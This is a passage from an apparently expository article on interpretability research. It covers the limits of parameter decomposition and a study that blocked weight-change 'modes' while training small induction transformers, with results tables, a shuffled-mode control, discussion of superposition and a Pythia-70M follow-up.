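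The whole decomposition has the same weakness. A short search for damaging combinations finds ones that change the model's predictions moderately, and a longer search finds ones that make them collapse. Even without a search, running the model on only the components it supposedly needs raises its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The components are therefore useful approximations rather than a complete account of what this small model learned.

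### Blocking a direction during training

Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't show whether training could have produced the same ability with other weights. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) tested this by preventing a network from changing its weights in certain directions during training.

Honarvar first trained small one-layer transformers normally and saved their weights at intervals. The change between two saved copies is a long list with one number per weight. A standard decomposition of all these changes gives "modes", which are directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions. Each recorded change is a sum of modes,

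*change*ₜ = *a*₁ₜ*m*₁ + *a*₂ₜ*m*₂ + …,

where *a*ₖₜ is how far the weights moved along mode *m*ₖ during interval *t*. Honarvar ranked the modes by how much they changed the network's outputs, which can differ from how far they moved the weights.

The task was induction, in which a network has to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. After "A C B D A", for example, the answer is "C". The networks trained on 864 of the 1,080 possible sequences, and Honarvar tested them on the other 216. He then restarted each network from the same initial weights and removed the leading modes from every gradient:

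*g*′ = *g* − Σ (*m*ₖ·*g*)*m*ₖ.

The weights could still move in every other direction. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out sequences after 7,000 steps, over five random starts:

| Blocked during training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% |
| The leading mode | 29.8% |
| The three leading modes | 21.5% |
| The five leading modes | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but less effect on outputs | 86% to 89% |
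| Leading modes with their entries shuffled | about 96% |

By 10,000 steps, none of the networks with blocked leading modes had reached 90% accuracy, while all of the unrestricted networks and all of those with blocked shuffled modes had. The shuffled modes are a control. Blocking them removes just as many directions, and the shuffling keeps each entry within its original group of weights but changes which weights move together. Since blocking them did no harm, the loss of a few directions can't alone explain the failure.

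A network that loses weights after training can use only the backups it already has. Honarvar's networks had thousands of steps to learn induction another way but did not. This is much stronger evidence than removing weights after training that learning depended on the blocked directions, although more training might eventually have succeeded. The experiment also complements those that blocked gradients in Othello and story models, because it leaves the reward in place and restricts how the weights can change in response.

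The superposition objection also applies here. The decomposition groups weights that change at the same time, so if a network learned two unrelated features over the same period, one mode could contain both. Blocking that mode would stop both from forming, even though they share no computation. The number of modes doesn't resolve this either. Honarvar estimated that an average of 3.8 modes effectively contributed to copying a token, 11.0 to induction and 13.0 to memorising random labels. Induction has a general rule, but it used a similar number of modes to memorising random labels, which have none.

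Parameter decomposition might give better directions to block, because it separates weights by which inputs depend on them rather than by when they changed. Experimenters could decompose a trained model, retrain it from the same starting point with one component blocked, and see which features fail to form. If a family of features came from a shared computation, and no member was worth learning alone, the whole family should be missing. Members that were worth learning separately could still form through other weights.

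Honarvar's causal test covers only the small induction networks. For Pythia-70M, he used saved copies of the model from one public training run to reconstruct how its outputs changed during training. Twenty of the 50 available modes accounted for about 97% of the variance in those changes on new text, but the reconstruction never gave the same top prediction as the trained model. The variance is measured across all 50,304 possible tokens, while the top prediction depends only on which token scores highest.
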